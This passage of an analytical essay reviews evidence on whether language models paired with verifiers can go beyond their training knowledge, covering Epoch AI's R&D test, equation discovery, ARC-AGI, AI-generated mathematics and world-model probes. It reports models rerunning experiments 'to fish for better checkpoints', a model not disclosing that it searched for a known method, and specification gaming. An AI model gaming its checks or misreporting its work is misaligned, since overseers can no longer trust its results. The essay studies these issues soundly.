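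*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) takes a similar approach to numerical planning problems, some of which are hard to express in the standard planning language. Its heuristics often matched the best specialised planners, again without calling the language model during the search.

A search can compensate for a rough heuristic, but only if the heuristic suits the domain. In Floortile, where robots paint patterns on a floor without trapping themselves, the search solved 4 of 90 problems with DeepSeek-R1's heuristic and 10 with the standard one. Corrêa and colleagues had already tried using Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate 100 heuristics for this domain instead of 25, but this made little difference.

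## What happens when the answer lies beyond what the model already knows?

Disguising a planning problem hides its familiar words, but the usual method still solves it. A harder test keeps the verifier but requires an idea the model has never seen. If a verifier can make up for missing knowledge, the search should still succeed, but more slowly.

Tests whose answers lie beyond what a model knows are hard to build, because nobody can list everything the model has learned. Researchers have used papers published after a model's training, altered versions of known problems, and problems that nobody had solved.

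### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way to train a language model after pre-training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments and no internet access. The goal was to match the result of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method that neither model had seen.

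SDPO lets a model learn from failed attempts. When the model is given feedback on a failure, such as an error message, it predicts the next tokens differently. SDPO trains it to make those improved predictions without the feedback. *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, which applies the method to hard problems, notes that this is useful because, when the verifier returns only pass or fail, the model can't learn from ordinary training until it has found a solution.

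On a generous reading, Sol's best method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and adjusting for speed lowers the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. This was close to a natural ablation of knowledge, because the task and the verifier stayed the same while the models differed in whether they knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its write-up, but it had searched the code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and dropped it after several discouraging experiments. Neither model matched the original paper.

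The newer models are also stronger, so GPT-6 Astra might have beaten Sol without knowing about SDPO. To make a comparison with the model held fixed, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but Fable 5 still fell short of the original result. Knowing the idea was not enough because the model also had to turn it into working code and interpret the experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

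A training run is also a much worse verifier than a plan validator, because it is slow and expensive and its score varies by chance. Both models took advantage of that variation by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best result. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Some of the failure may therefore come from poor checking. A single target method is also very little evidence.

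*ResearchGym* (2026) applies a similar design to conference papers from 2025. It removes each paper's main method, keeps the data and the weaker methods, and uses the authors' own result as the target. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a stricter test, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the same team writes that agents have, by contrast, made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

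Some research by AI has gone better than this. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 introduced new ideas in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, while two other models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly shortened the training schedule. *A-Evolve Training* describes a system that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. It scored 0.86 in a public competition where the best human entry scored 0.87. But entrants can do well in such a competition by choosing skilfully among known techniques, so it doesn't test for the kind of idea that Epoch AI wanted.

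### Equations with and without the science

Other researchers have deliberately added or removed knowledge, so they don't have to compare models of different strength. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for an equation to fit a set of measurements. The language model writes the equation's form as a short program, with blanks for the numbers. An ordinary optimiser fills in the blanks, and the system scores each equation by how well it fits the data. An evolutionary loop like FunSearch's then shows the model the better equations again.

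On a standard collection of physics equations, the system reached a low error within 20 rounds, apparently because the model remembered the formulas. So Shojaee and colleagues made up new problems. In one, an object at position x with velocity v has the acceleration

F sin(ωt) − αv³ − βxv − δx·e^(γx).

Each term looks like something from a physics course, but the combination is unusual. Another problem is about the growth of *E. coli* bacteria, with invented formulas for the effects of temperature and acidity. A third uses real measurements of how aluminium stretches under load.

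The table gives the error on data outside the range the system had seen. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Problem | Best conventional method | LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 | LLM-SR with Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Oscillator 2 (above) | 0.0015 | 0.00004 | 0.0291 |
| Bacterial growth | 1.01 | 0.026 | 0.0037 |
| Aluminium | 0.130 | 0.052 | 0.095 |

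The conventional search methods, which start with no scientific knowledge, ran for more than two million iterations, while LLM-SR ran for about 2,500, with four equations in each. LLM-SR's advantage was by far the largest on bacterial growth. Biologists usually write the growth rate as a product of separate effects, and the invented equation kept that structure, so knowing the convention gave a model a large advantage. The best conventional method came close to LLM-SR on the first oscillator and beat the Mixtral version on the second. Knowledge seems to have helped most where the new answer still followed the conventions of its field.

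Shojaee and colleagues also ran ablations on the second oscillator with GPT-3.5. Removing the description of the problem and its variables made the results considerably worse. GPT-3.5 still had the same knowledge of physics, but the prompt no longer indicated that this knowledge was relevant.

Removing the loop also made the results much worse, raising the error on ordinary test data from about 0.0000002 to 0.10. PySR, a conventional evolutionary method, got 0.0002 on the same data. On this problem, a long search with no knowledge of physics did far better than a model that knew physics but couldn't build on its earlier attempts, and combining search with that knowledge did better than either. This is some of the stronger evidence for relying on search, although it comes from a single problem and an old model, and a four-term equation is a fairly small target.

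*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says equation discovery by language models is still "far from solved", partly because standard tests contain famous equations, which makes it hard to tell whether a model discovered an equation or remembered it.

### Adding knowledge from outside

In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a system more knowledge than its model had. Their system, DeepEvolve, runs an evolutionary loop. Before each change to the program, it plans research questions, searches the web for answers and writes a proposal. They compared versions with and without these steps on two problems.

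One was to improve a program that predicts properties of molecules. Without the research steps, 100 rounds raised the program's score only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best version came from the first generation of changes. With the research steps, the score reached 0.815 in the fifth generation. The improved program used ideas from chemistry, such as focusing on groups of atoms that recur in many molecules.

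The other problem was to pack between 26 and 32 circles into a square, scored by the average sum of the radii. The system reached 2.735 without the research steps and 2.981 with them. The second figure looks too high. Adding a circle can't lower the best possible sum, so the average over 26 to 32 circles can't exceed the best sum for 32, and several models in the CodeEvolve study converged on 2.93957 for 32 circles. Either the published score isn't a plain average, or the scorer accepted circles that overlapped or stuck out of the square.

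That leaves the molecules, where the gain was real but small. The version without research also lacked the planning and the written proposals, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of knowledge. Liu and colleagues could have isolated it by keeping those steps and switching off only the web search.

In *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) studied the knowledge a language model gets from training. Their system repeatedly picks the next molecule to test from a fixed list, rather than inventing new ones, using a statistical model of the results so far. In most of the experiments, the language model only turned each molecule's written formula into numbers for the statistical model.

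General-purpose models, including one with 7 billion parameters, tended to do worse than *fingerprints*, a simple method from 1965 that records which fragments a molecule contains. T5-Chem, a language model with about 200 million parameters that was trained on chemistry, generally did better than both. MolFormer, which is smaller than T5-Chem but was trained on about three times as much chemistry data, did slightly better on average when the system had a single goal. In a small test with 200 molecules, T5-Chem also beat GPT-4, which picked molecules directly from a prompt and cost $12 to $18 per run.

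These models are all old, and current ones know far more chemistry. But comparing general T5 with T5-Chem is about as close as one can get to ablating knowledge without training new models. The comparison suggests that fluency in ordinary language did not make up for a lack of chemistry knowledge. Fine-tuning on the molecules tested so far usually improved both models, so they didn't need all the knowledge at the start.

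### Does a loop only bring out what is already there?

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) set out to show that an agent discovers more if it follows the scientific method, but ended up arguing nearly the opposite. The agent's task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Before each change to the program, the agent wrote a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, and afterwards it had to explain any difference between the prediction and the result. The finished program scored 0.842 on average, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast.

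To examine the method's parts, Smith then tested ten versions of the loop with the language model GLM-4.7. For comparison, Smith calculated how well the system would do by starting afresh 15 times and keeping the best program. Seven of the ten versions did not beat that result. The table compares the two extremes with the fresh starts. The first column comes from the small benchmark that guided the search, and the second from a separate benchmark with real genomic data.

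| Arrangement | Average best score after 15 attempts | Best program on the separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with the full scientific method | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Loop with a minimal prompt | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| Fresh starts, no loop | 0.846 | 0.876 |

The minimal prompt contained little more than the task, a starting program and the last attempt. The loop using this prompt clearly beat fresh starts on the small benchmark but had no lead on the separate one. Pushing the small-benchmark score too far lowered the separate score. In one run of another version, the separate score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 while the small-benchmark score kept climbing. The written predictions weren't much use either. Depending on the version, results fell inside the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, and the agents didn't get better at predicting during a run.

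Smith concludes that such loops draw on what the model learned in training, and that "no process reliably exceeded what its prior contained". This claim is stronger than the data support. Smith took the best of 197 fresh attempts as the limit of the model's knowledge, but more attempts could have raised it. One CodeEvolve run did score higher, at 0.882, although Smith could not repeat this. The scores may also have clustered because they were near the benchmark's maximum rather than the model's limit. Each fresh attempt also used about a million tokens, so it was much more than a single guess.

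Most of the winning program's parts are standard, such as counting short DNA words and refining the candidates with a well-known statistical method. But Smith found no existing tool that chooses starting words and ranks results in the same way. Even if the model was only recombining things it knew, the program beat a tool that specialists had developed over many years.

### Puzzles built to resist memory

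François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that memorised answers would help little. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. This suits generate-and-test, because the solver can write a possible rule as a program and run it on the example pairs.

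Ryan Greenblatt tried this in 2024 and described it in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, including revisions of the most promising ones, and the system chose among them by how well they fitted the examples. It solved 50% of the public test puzzles, up from a previous best of 34%. Generating 8,000 programs makes up for about 13 bits of missing knowledge, so GPT-4o wasn't very far from a correct program on many of these unfamiliar puzzles. Greenblatt also gave it detailed worked examples and a better way of presenting the grids as text.

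Later versions of ARC-AGI were much harder for models at first. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1%.

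Within months, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

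The number of actions matters here because the game is the verifier. A player that relied on the verifier would try huge numbers of moves and keep whatever worked. GPT-6 Astra needed little of this external testing, though it may have searched a lot in its own reasoning. Developers can train models on similar games, so the levels may be more familiar than they look, but the model still has to work out each game's rules as it plays. It presumably already knows how to investigate something unfamiliar, and that knowledge can lead to answers that appear nowhere in the training data.

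### New mathematics

Solving an unsolved problem is the best guarantee that a model's answer is new, although specialists occasionally overlook an existing solution. By that standard, the mathematical results of 2026 are the main evidence that models can go beyond what people have already written down.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that three of the manuscripts contained a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. So it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them with very little repeated sampling from outside the model.

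A single prompt can still lead to a lot of work, and OpenAI hasn't said how much text the model produced for each problem. As with the programming contests, much of the search may have happened within single attempts, where the model had to judge its own ideas. Only about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a computer proof checker, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. For the rest, human readers may have been the only external verifiers.

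The budget for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was at the other extreme. OpenAI's proof shows that these equations can produce infinite speeds even under a smooth outside force. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent.

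Even this much search is tiny compared with what a blind search would need. If each agent had made one independent attempt at the whole proof, the 10,000 attempts would make up for about 13 bits of missing information. If each had made a new attempt every minute, the 53 million attempts would make up for less than 26 bits. A uniform guesser would have to make up for hundreds of bits to find a program of five short lines.

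However, agents can split a proof into intermediate results and check each one separately. Suppose a proof consists of 100 such results, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving each one per attempt. If it had to prove them all in the same attempt, it would need about 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Proving them separately would take about 100,000, which a budget like OpenAI's could easily cover. So a sound verifier may have contributed a lot, and the calculation in the previous paragraph understates what the search could do.

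But the proposer or people have to plan the proof by choosing the 100 intermediate results. A proof checker can confirm that a result is true without showing whether it helps complete the proof.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about who supplied the plan in this case. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. If the central idea came from outside, the agents had much less to discover, and the result is better evidence of their ability to carry out a plan than to invent one. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof for the case with no outside force, also with heavy use of AI.

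### Recombining known techniques

A common explanation for these results is that the models recombine techniques from the literature. Before the autumn's results, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI was good at working through the long tail of open problems and "knocking off the easiest". A success rate of 9% on 4,000 problems fits that description quite well, but the Navier–Stokes problem does not, since mathematicians had worked on it for decades. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* discusses other problems an OpenAI model solved and quotes Claude Fable 5's opinion that any one of them could support a case for a Fields Medal.

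Recombination may well explain even the hardest of these results, but that doesn't make them easy to reach. If a mathematician knows 10,000 techniques and a proof needs ten of them in the right order, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences. Someone choosing at random would be about 133 bits short, and using 10,000 agents would make up for only 13 of those bits. A model that finds the right sequence must have a good idea of where each technique applies and what it leaves to be done, which is a large part of what mathematicians mean by knowing a subject.

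Whether an answer combines older ideas also doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. SDPO combines learning from feedback with having a model teach itself. Sol and Fable 5 presumably knew about both ideas but didn't combine them, or at least not in a form that worked.

The difference may come from how results are checked. A proof checker gives a quick, exact answer, whereas the models in Epoch AI's test had to spend GPU time on every experiment and then guess whether an improvement was luck. Some of the mathematical results also came from newer models.

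The difference in how the two tests counted success is another reason for caution. OpenAI's model could fail on more than 3,600 of 4,000 problems and still produce a remarkable set of results, while Epoch AI chose one target in advance and counted anything else as falling short. A researcher who had picked one of those 4,000 problems beforehand would probably have reported a failure too. A fairer comparison would choose many unpublished results in both fields in advance, give the same models the same budgets, and report how often they failed.

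## Does proposing good candidates require a world model?

A proposer that finds a proof or a plan within a feasible budget must strongly favour good candidates. But a proposer that had only memorised what usually works could narrow the search just as much as one with a world model, meaning one that can predict what an action would do even in a situation it has never met. Showing that a proposer has a world model therefore requires evidence beyond its success at search.

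### A table of known techniques

Suppose someone has solved a Rubik's Cube except for the top layer. Speed-solvers memorise 57 sequences of turns that make the top face a single colour, and another 21 that move the remaining pieces into place. A table that lists each pattern with its sequence is a good proposer because it gives the right pair of sequences on the first try, and the verifier only has to check the finished cube.

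The table would help even a proposer that never looked at the cube. The sequences combine in 81,664 ways, counting the extra turns of the top layer that may be needed before, between and after them, and at least one combination always works. A long random series of turns would solve the cube about once in 43 quintillion tries. So the table supplies about 49 of the 65 missing bits before anyone checks which pattern is on top.

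Yet the table can't predict what the cube will look like after the third turn of a sequence, or what would happen if the solver left a turn out. The people who found the sequences could work that out, but the table, much like DENDRAL's recipes, records only their results.

Repainting the stickers would be a poor way to tell whether a solver has a model or only a lookup table. A table that lists colours would fail, but a solver that has a model and relies on the usual colours might fail too. Mystery Blocks World has the same problem. Changing the problem statement isn't enough either. AlphaCode's programs changed when the wording did, but the output of any table with separate entries for the different problems would also change.

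A better test is to lock the top layer. Every position still has a solution, because turns of the other five faces can reproduce a turn of the top one, and the verifier works as before. But most of the memorised sequences turn the top layer, and the table contains no replacements for them. A proposer that can predict the effect of each turn could search for a new sequence.

### When success does imply a world model

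The table handles one kind of goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. If the agent presses a red button, it succeeds when the door opens at most 50 times in the next 100 pulls. If it presses a blue button, it succeeds when the door opens more than 50 times. An agent that is good at reaching goals will press blue. If the threshold rises from 50 to 90, it will press red. It switches at a threshold of around 70, so an observer can estimate the probability from the agent's choices without looking inside it.

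Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state. The error in the observer's estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. When P is 0.7 and n is 101, the best possible agent's choices reveal P to within 0.065. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often, the error can reach 0.205, but raising n to 1,001 brings it back to 0.065. So an agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

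The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the rules never change;
- the agent sees the whole state;
- the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances;
- its success rate stays above the minimum for every goal up to length n, although the proof uses only a small selection of them.

Real agents usually don't meet the last condition. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, but Richens and colleagues could still extract models that were accurate on average. They also prove that an agent whose goals all depend only on the next step needs no model.

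*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state. The extension requires the agent to reach each goal more than half as often as the best possible agent. Without that condition, an agent could toss a coin between the red and blue buttons, and its choices would reveal nothing. The goals must also concern the actual state of the world, because an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only its observations without knowing the underlying state.

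A proposer in a generate-and-test loop rarely meets these conditions. A language model usually samples at random, and its individual samples often fall far below the success rate that Cifuentes requires. AlphaCode, for example, discarded about 99% of its programs. In many tasks, the proposer also submits one candidate and receives one verdict, which is closer to the single-step case where no world model is necessary.

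The complete system, including its verifier, may do well enough for the theorem to apply, but the theorem then implies only that there is a world model somewhere in the system. VAL uses a full description of what each action does, so GPT-4 and VAL together contain a world model even if GPT-4 only guesses.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the harder planning problems come much closer to meeting the conditions. Many of those problems required long plans and Gemini had no verifier, so it must have been able to keep track of what each action did. But the prompt supplied the rules of each domain, so the results show that Gemini can use a model of a small world that someone else has described, not that it had learned one for itself.

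### A board inside the network

Researchers can also look for a world model inside a network. In the board game Othello, each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of squares. The training data didn't include the board or the rules.

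The move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a second version without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The second version made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also altered the activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. Othello-GPT then tended to choose moves that were legal on the altered board.

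Later work found the board easier to read than this suggests. The original researchers had needed a fairly complex probe, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear one works if it labels pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. They also changed the model's moves by adding a vector to its activations. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version of the model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

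Richens and colleagues distinguish representing the current state from predicting how it will change, and count only the second as a world model. Othello-GPT seems to do some of both. Its input contains only moves, so it can represent the current board only by computing which discs each move flips. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats it as a good example of a model that tracks a changing world.

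How the network does this is less clear. Nanda and colleagues found hints that it uses several separate circuits to predict legal moves near the end of a game. Researchers who studied Othello-GPT's internals in 2024 described it as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that don't form one coherent model.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models on Othello and then fine-tuned them to output the board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The models seemed to recover enough of the board to choose the next move, which is all that their training had rewarded. Proposing good candidates may likewise require only a partial model of the world, enough to choose the next candidate.

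### Good directions from a bad map

High accuracy on the next move can also be misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

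They therefore designed two stricter measures. *Compression* tests whether a model treats two sequences that lead to the same situation as equivalent, since the same continuations are legal after both. *Distinction* tests whether it can tell two different situations apart by finding continuations that are legal in only one of them.

Their main test used taxi trips in Manhattan, which they converted into directions such as "east, north, north". They trained models on three kinds of route between the same sort of endpoints: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and random walks. The table gives the results in percent. The second column shows how often a probe could read the taxi's current location from the model's activity.

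| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location found by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | About 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | About 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The first model was very good at proposing routes. For pairs of endpoints it hadn't seen in training, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But when two routes led to the same place, it usually failed to treat them as equivalent.

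The distinction scores may slightly understate what the two models trained on shortest routes learned. The measure counts a turn as acceptable only if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and a model that has learned efficient routes may give a legal but wasteful turn less than that. This problem doesn't apply to the random-walk model, which still scored only 50% on compression. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional random errors.

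The researchers tested the models with detours, sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a different legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. When they did this to 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to about two-thirds. At 50%, it produced no valid routes, so even a verifier with a street map would have had nothing to accept. The random-walk model did much better, still producing valid routes 74% of the time when random detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

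Othello-GPT showed the same pattern. It did well on both measures when trained on random games, but the version trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. Models seem to learn less about what else is possible from games and trips that follow a sensible strategy. Ordinary text may have the same weakness, because people mostly write down things that work. Newer language models also learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, which exposes them to many more mistakes.

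### An opponent that looks for gaps

The detours in Manhattan were fairly crude. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) instead built an opponent that played the legal chess moves it calculated were most likely to draw an illegal reply. They trained 24 small models on chess games, and the ones with the most data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Against most of the models, the opponent forced an illegal move in nearly every game.

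A model trained only to predict the next move in 16 million human games held up much better. The opponent beat it in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings, but in 67% after 20 random legal moves and 86% after 60. The random moves made the positions less familiar without changing the rules. This fits a model that has learned how people usually play more thoroughly than it has learned which moves are allowed.

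Balogh and Jelasity also question the evidence from probes. Their probes could decode the board from their chess models, but attacking that internal board was a poor way to cause illegal moves, and the probe often decoded the board correctly when the model selected an illegal move. They conclude that in most of the models the board plays no causal role in selecting a move. However, their probes read only the last layer. The Othello researchers also altered earlier layers, where a network might use the board before it selects a move, so the two results may be compatible.

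### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can predict the future accurately and still lack the kind of world model people hope for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model on planetary orbits in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, including for systems it had never seen.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model had discovered gravity along the way. They used what they call an *inductive bias probe*, in which they give a model a small amount of data for a new task and examine how it fills in the rest. A model that has learned Newton's laws should easily learn the force on a planet from a few examples, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance. This model predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar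 systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

They also ran a small test on three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models certainly knew Newton's law, so the more likely explanation is that they didn't recognise where to use it. As the SHA-256 task also showed, knowledge helps a model propose candidates only if the model applies it.

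In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the failure with orbits depended partly on how the model received its data. The original model had split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which ones were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. A model that could see 100 earlier positions then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When the model could see only the last two positions, it learned to compute forces, which a linear probe could read almost perfectly.

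The version that fitted ellipses made better predictions, but its model of orbits was narrow. If a rocket engine pushed the planet halfway through its orbit, the old ellipse would be wrong, while a model based on forces could include the push and still predict the path. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model of the underlying mechanism would work in situations far outside its training data, but they didn't test this. A model can therefore be more accurate on ordinary cases and do worse when the problem changes.

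These experiments show that a proposer can be very good at familiar problems without a coherent world model, so good proposals alone are weak evidence of one. Success after the rules change, or in an unfamiliar environment, is much better evidence. The experiments mostly used small networks trained on a single kind of data. The largest of the taxi models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the general language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish that today's leading models are equally incoherent.

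### A dilemma for the safety argument

Generate-and-test systems create a dilemma for anyone who argues that language models are safe because they lack a world model. If a verifier can substitute for understanding, lacking a world model doesn't limit what the system can do wherever a verifier exists. If it can't, the success of existing systems that combine a language model with a verifier suggests that the language model already has much of a world model.

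How much the first possibility matters depends on which harmful tasks have a usable verifier. Breaking into a computer has a natural verifier, since an attempt either works or fails, and an attacker can practise on a copy of the system. Deceiving an organisation for months lacks one, because every test involves real people, takes a long time, and may give the scheme away. A world model would still matter a great deal for that kind of task.

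A sceptic can accept the second possibility and reply that the model might be contributing a large stock of recipes. The table for Rubik's Cube, for example, contributes a lot without predicting anything. But a sceptic who says this can no longer claim that lacking a world model makes language models safe in general. The taxi model planned excellent routes with an incoherent map, and a harmful plan made of familiar steps might not need a better one. The safety argument would then cover only tasks that require something unfamiliar.

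### Narrow models and general ones

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent critic of language models, could reply that none of these systems has the relevant kind of world model. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed building agents around a learned model that predicts the consequences of their actions. He has also argued that text teaches a system too little about the physical world. On this view, a network that tracks an Othello board, or a program that knows a thousand proof techniques, is still far from an agent that can cope with any situation it meets.

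Richens and colleagues' theorem that a general agent must have a world model supports part of this reply and is close to LeCun's own premise. The theorem applies to one environment at a time, so a good model of Othello doesn't imply a good model of kitchens or governments. It also allows an imperfect agent to remain ignorant of rare events. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

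An agent can be dangerous without a model of everything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment. An agent that attacks computer networks needs to understand networks and perhaps the people who run them, but it doesn't need to know how a cup falls off a table.

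The newest models also look less narrow than this reply assumes. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 is hard to explain by a stock of recipes for particular games, because the player has to work out what its actions do in each new game. But the games are small and share a format, so they are still far from the open-ended world LeCun has in mind.

### People supply the setup

The sceptic can also argue that the understanding in these hybrids comes from people, who choose the problem, write the scoring function and repair both when the search goes wrong. If so, a working hybrid is weak evidence about how much the language model understands, and the hybrid poses little danger without the people who built it.

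Kambhampati and colleagues found that many claims that language models can plan came from tasks where the steps hardly interfere with one another, or where the agent can recover from a mistake. When they relaxed the rules of a planning problem so that actions no longer interfered, language models guessed working plans more often. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can foresee the effects of its actions.

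This argument is convincing about evidence but less reassuring about safety, because an attacker also needs less foresight in an environment that tolerates mistakes. An attacker can supply the setup as well as a mathematician can, and only has to do it once if others can copy the tool.

Language models can also do part of this work. Kambhampati and colleagues describe them as a rich source of approximate domain models, which people can correct and hand to a conventional planner. In their proposal, people are needed only while refining the domain model, and the planning can then run without them. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo could already write critics that were usable after small corrections. As models need fewer corrections, human involvement in the setup becomes a weaker safeguard.
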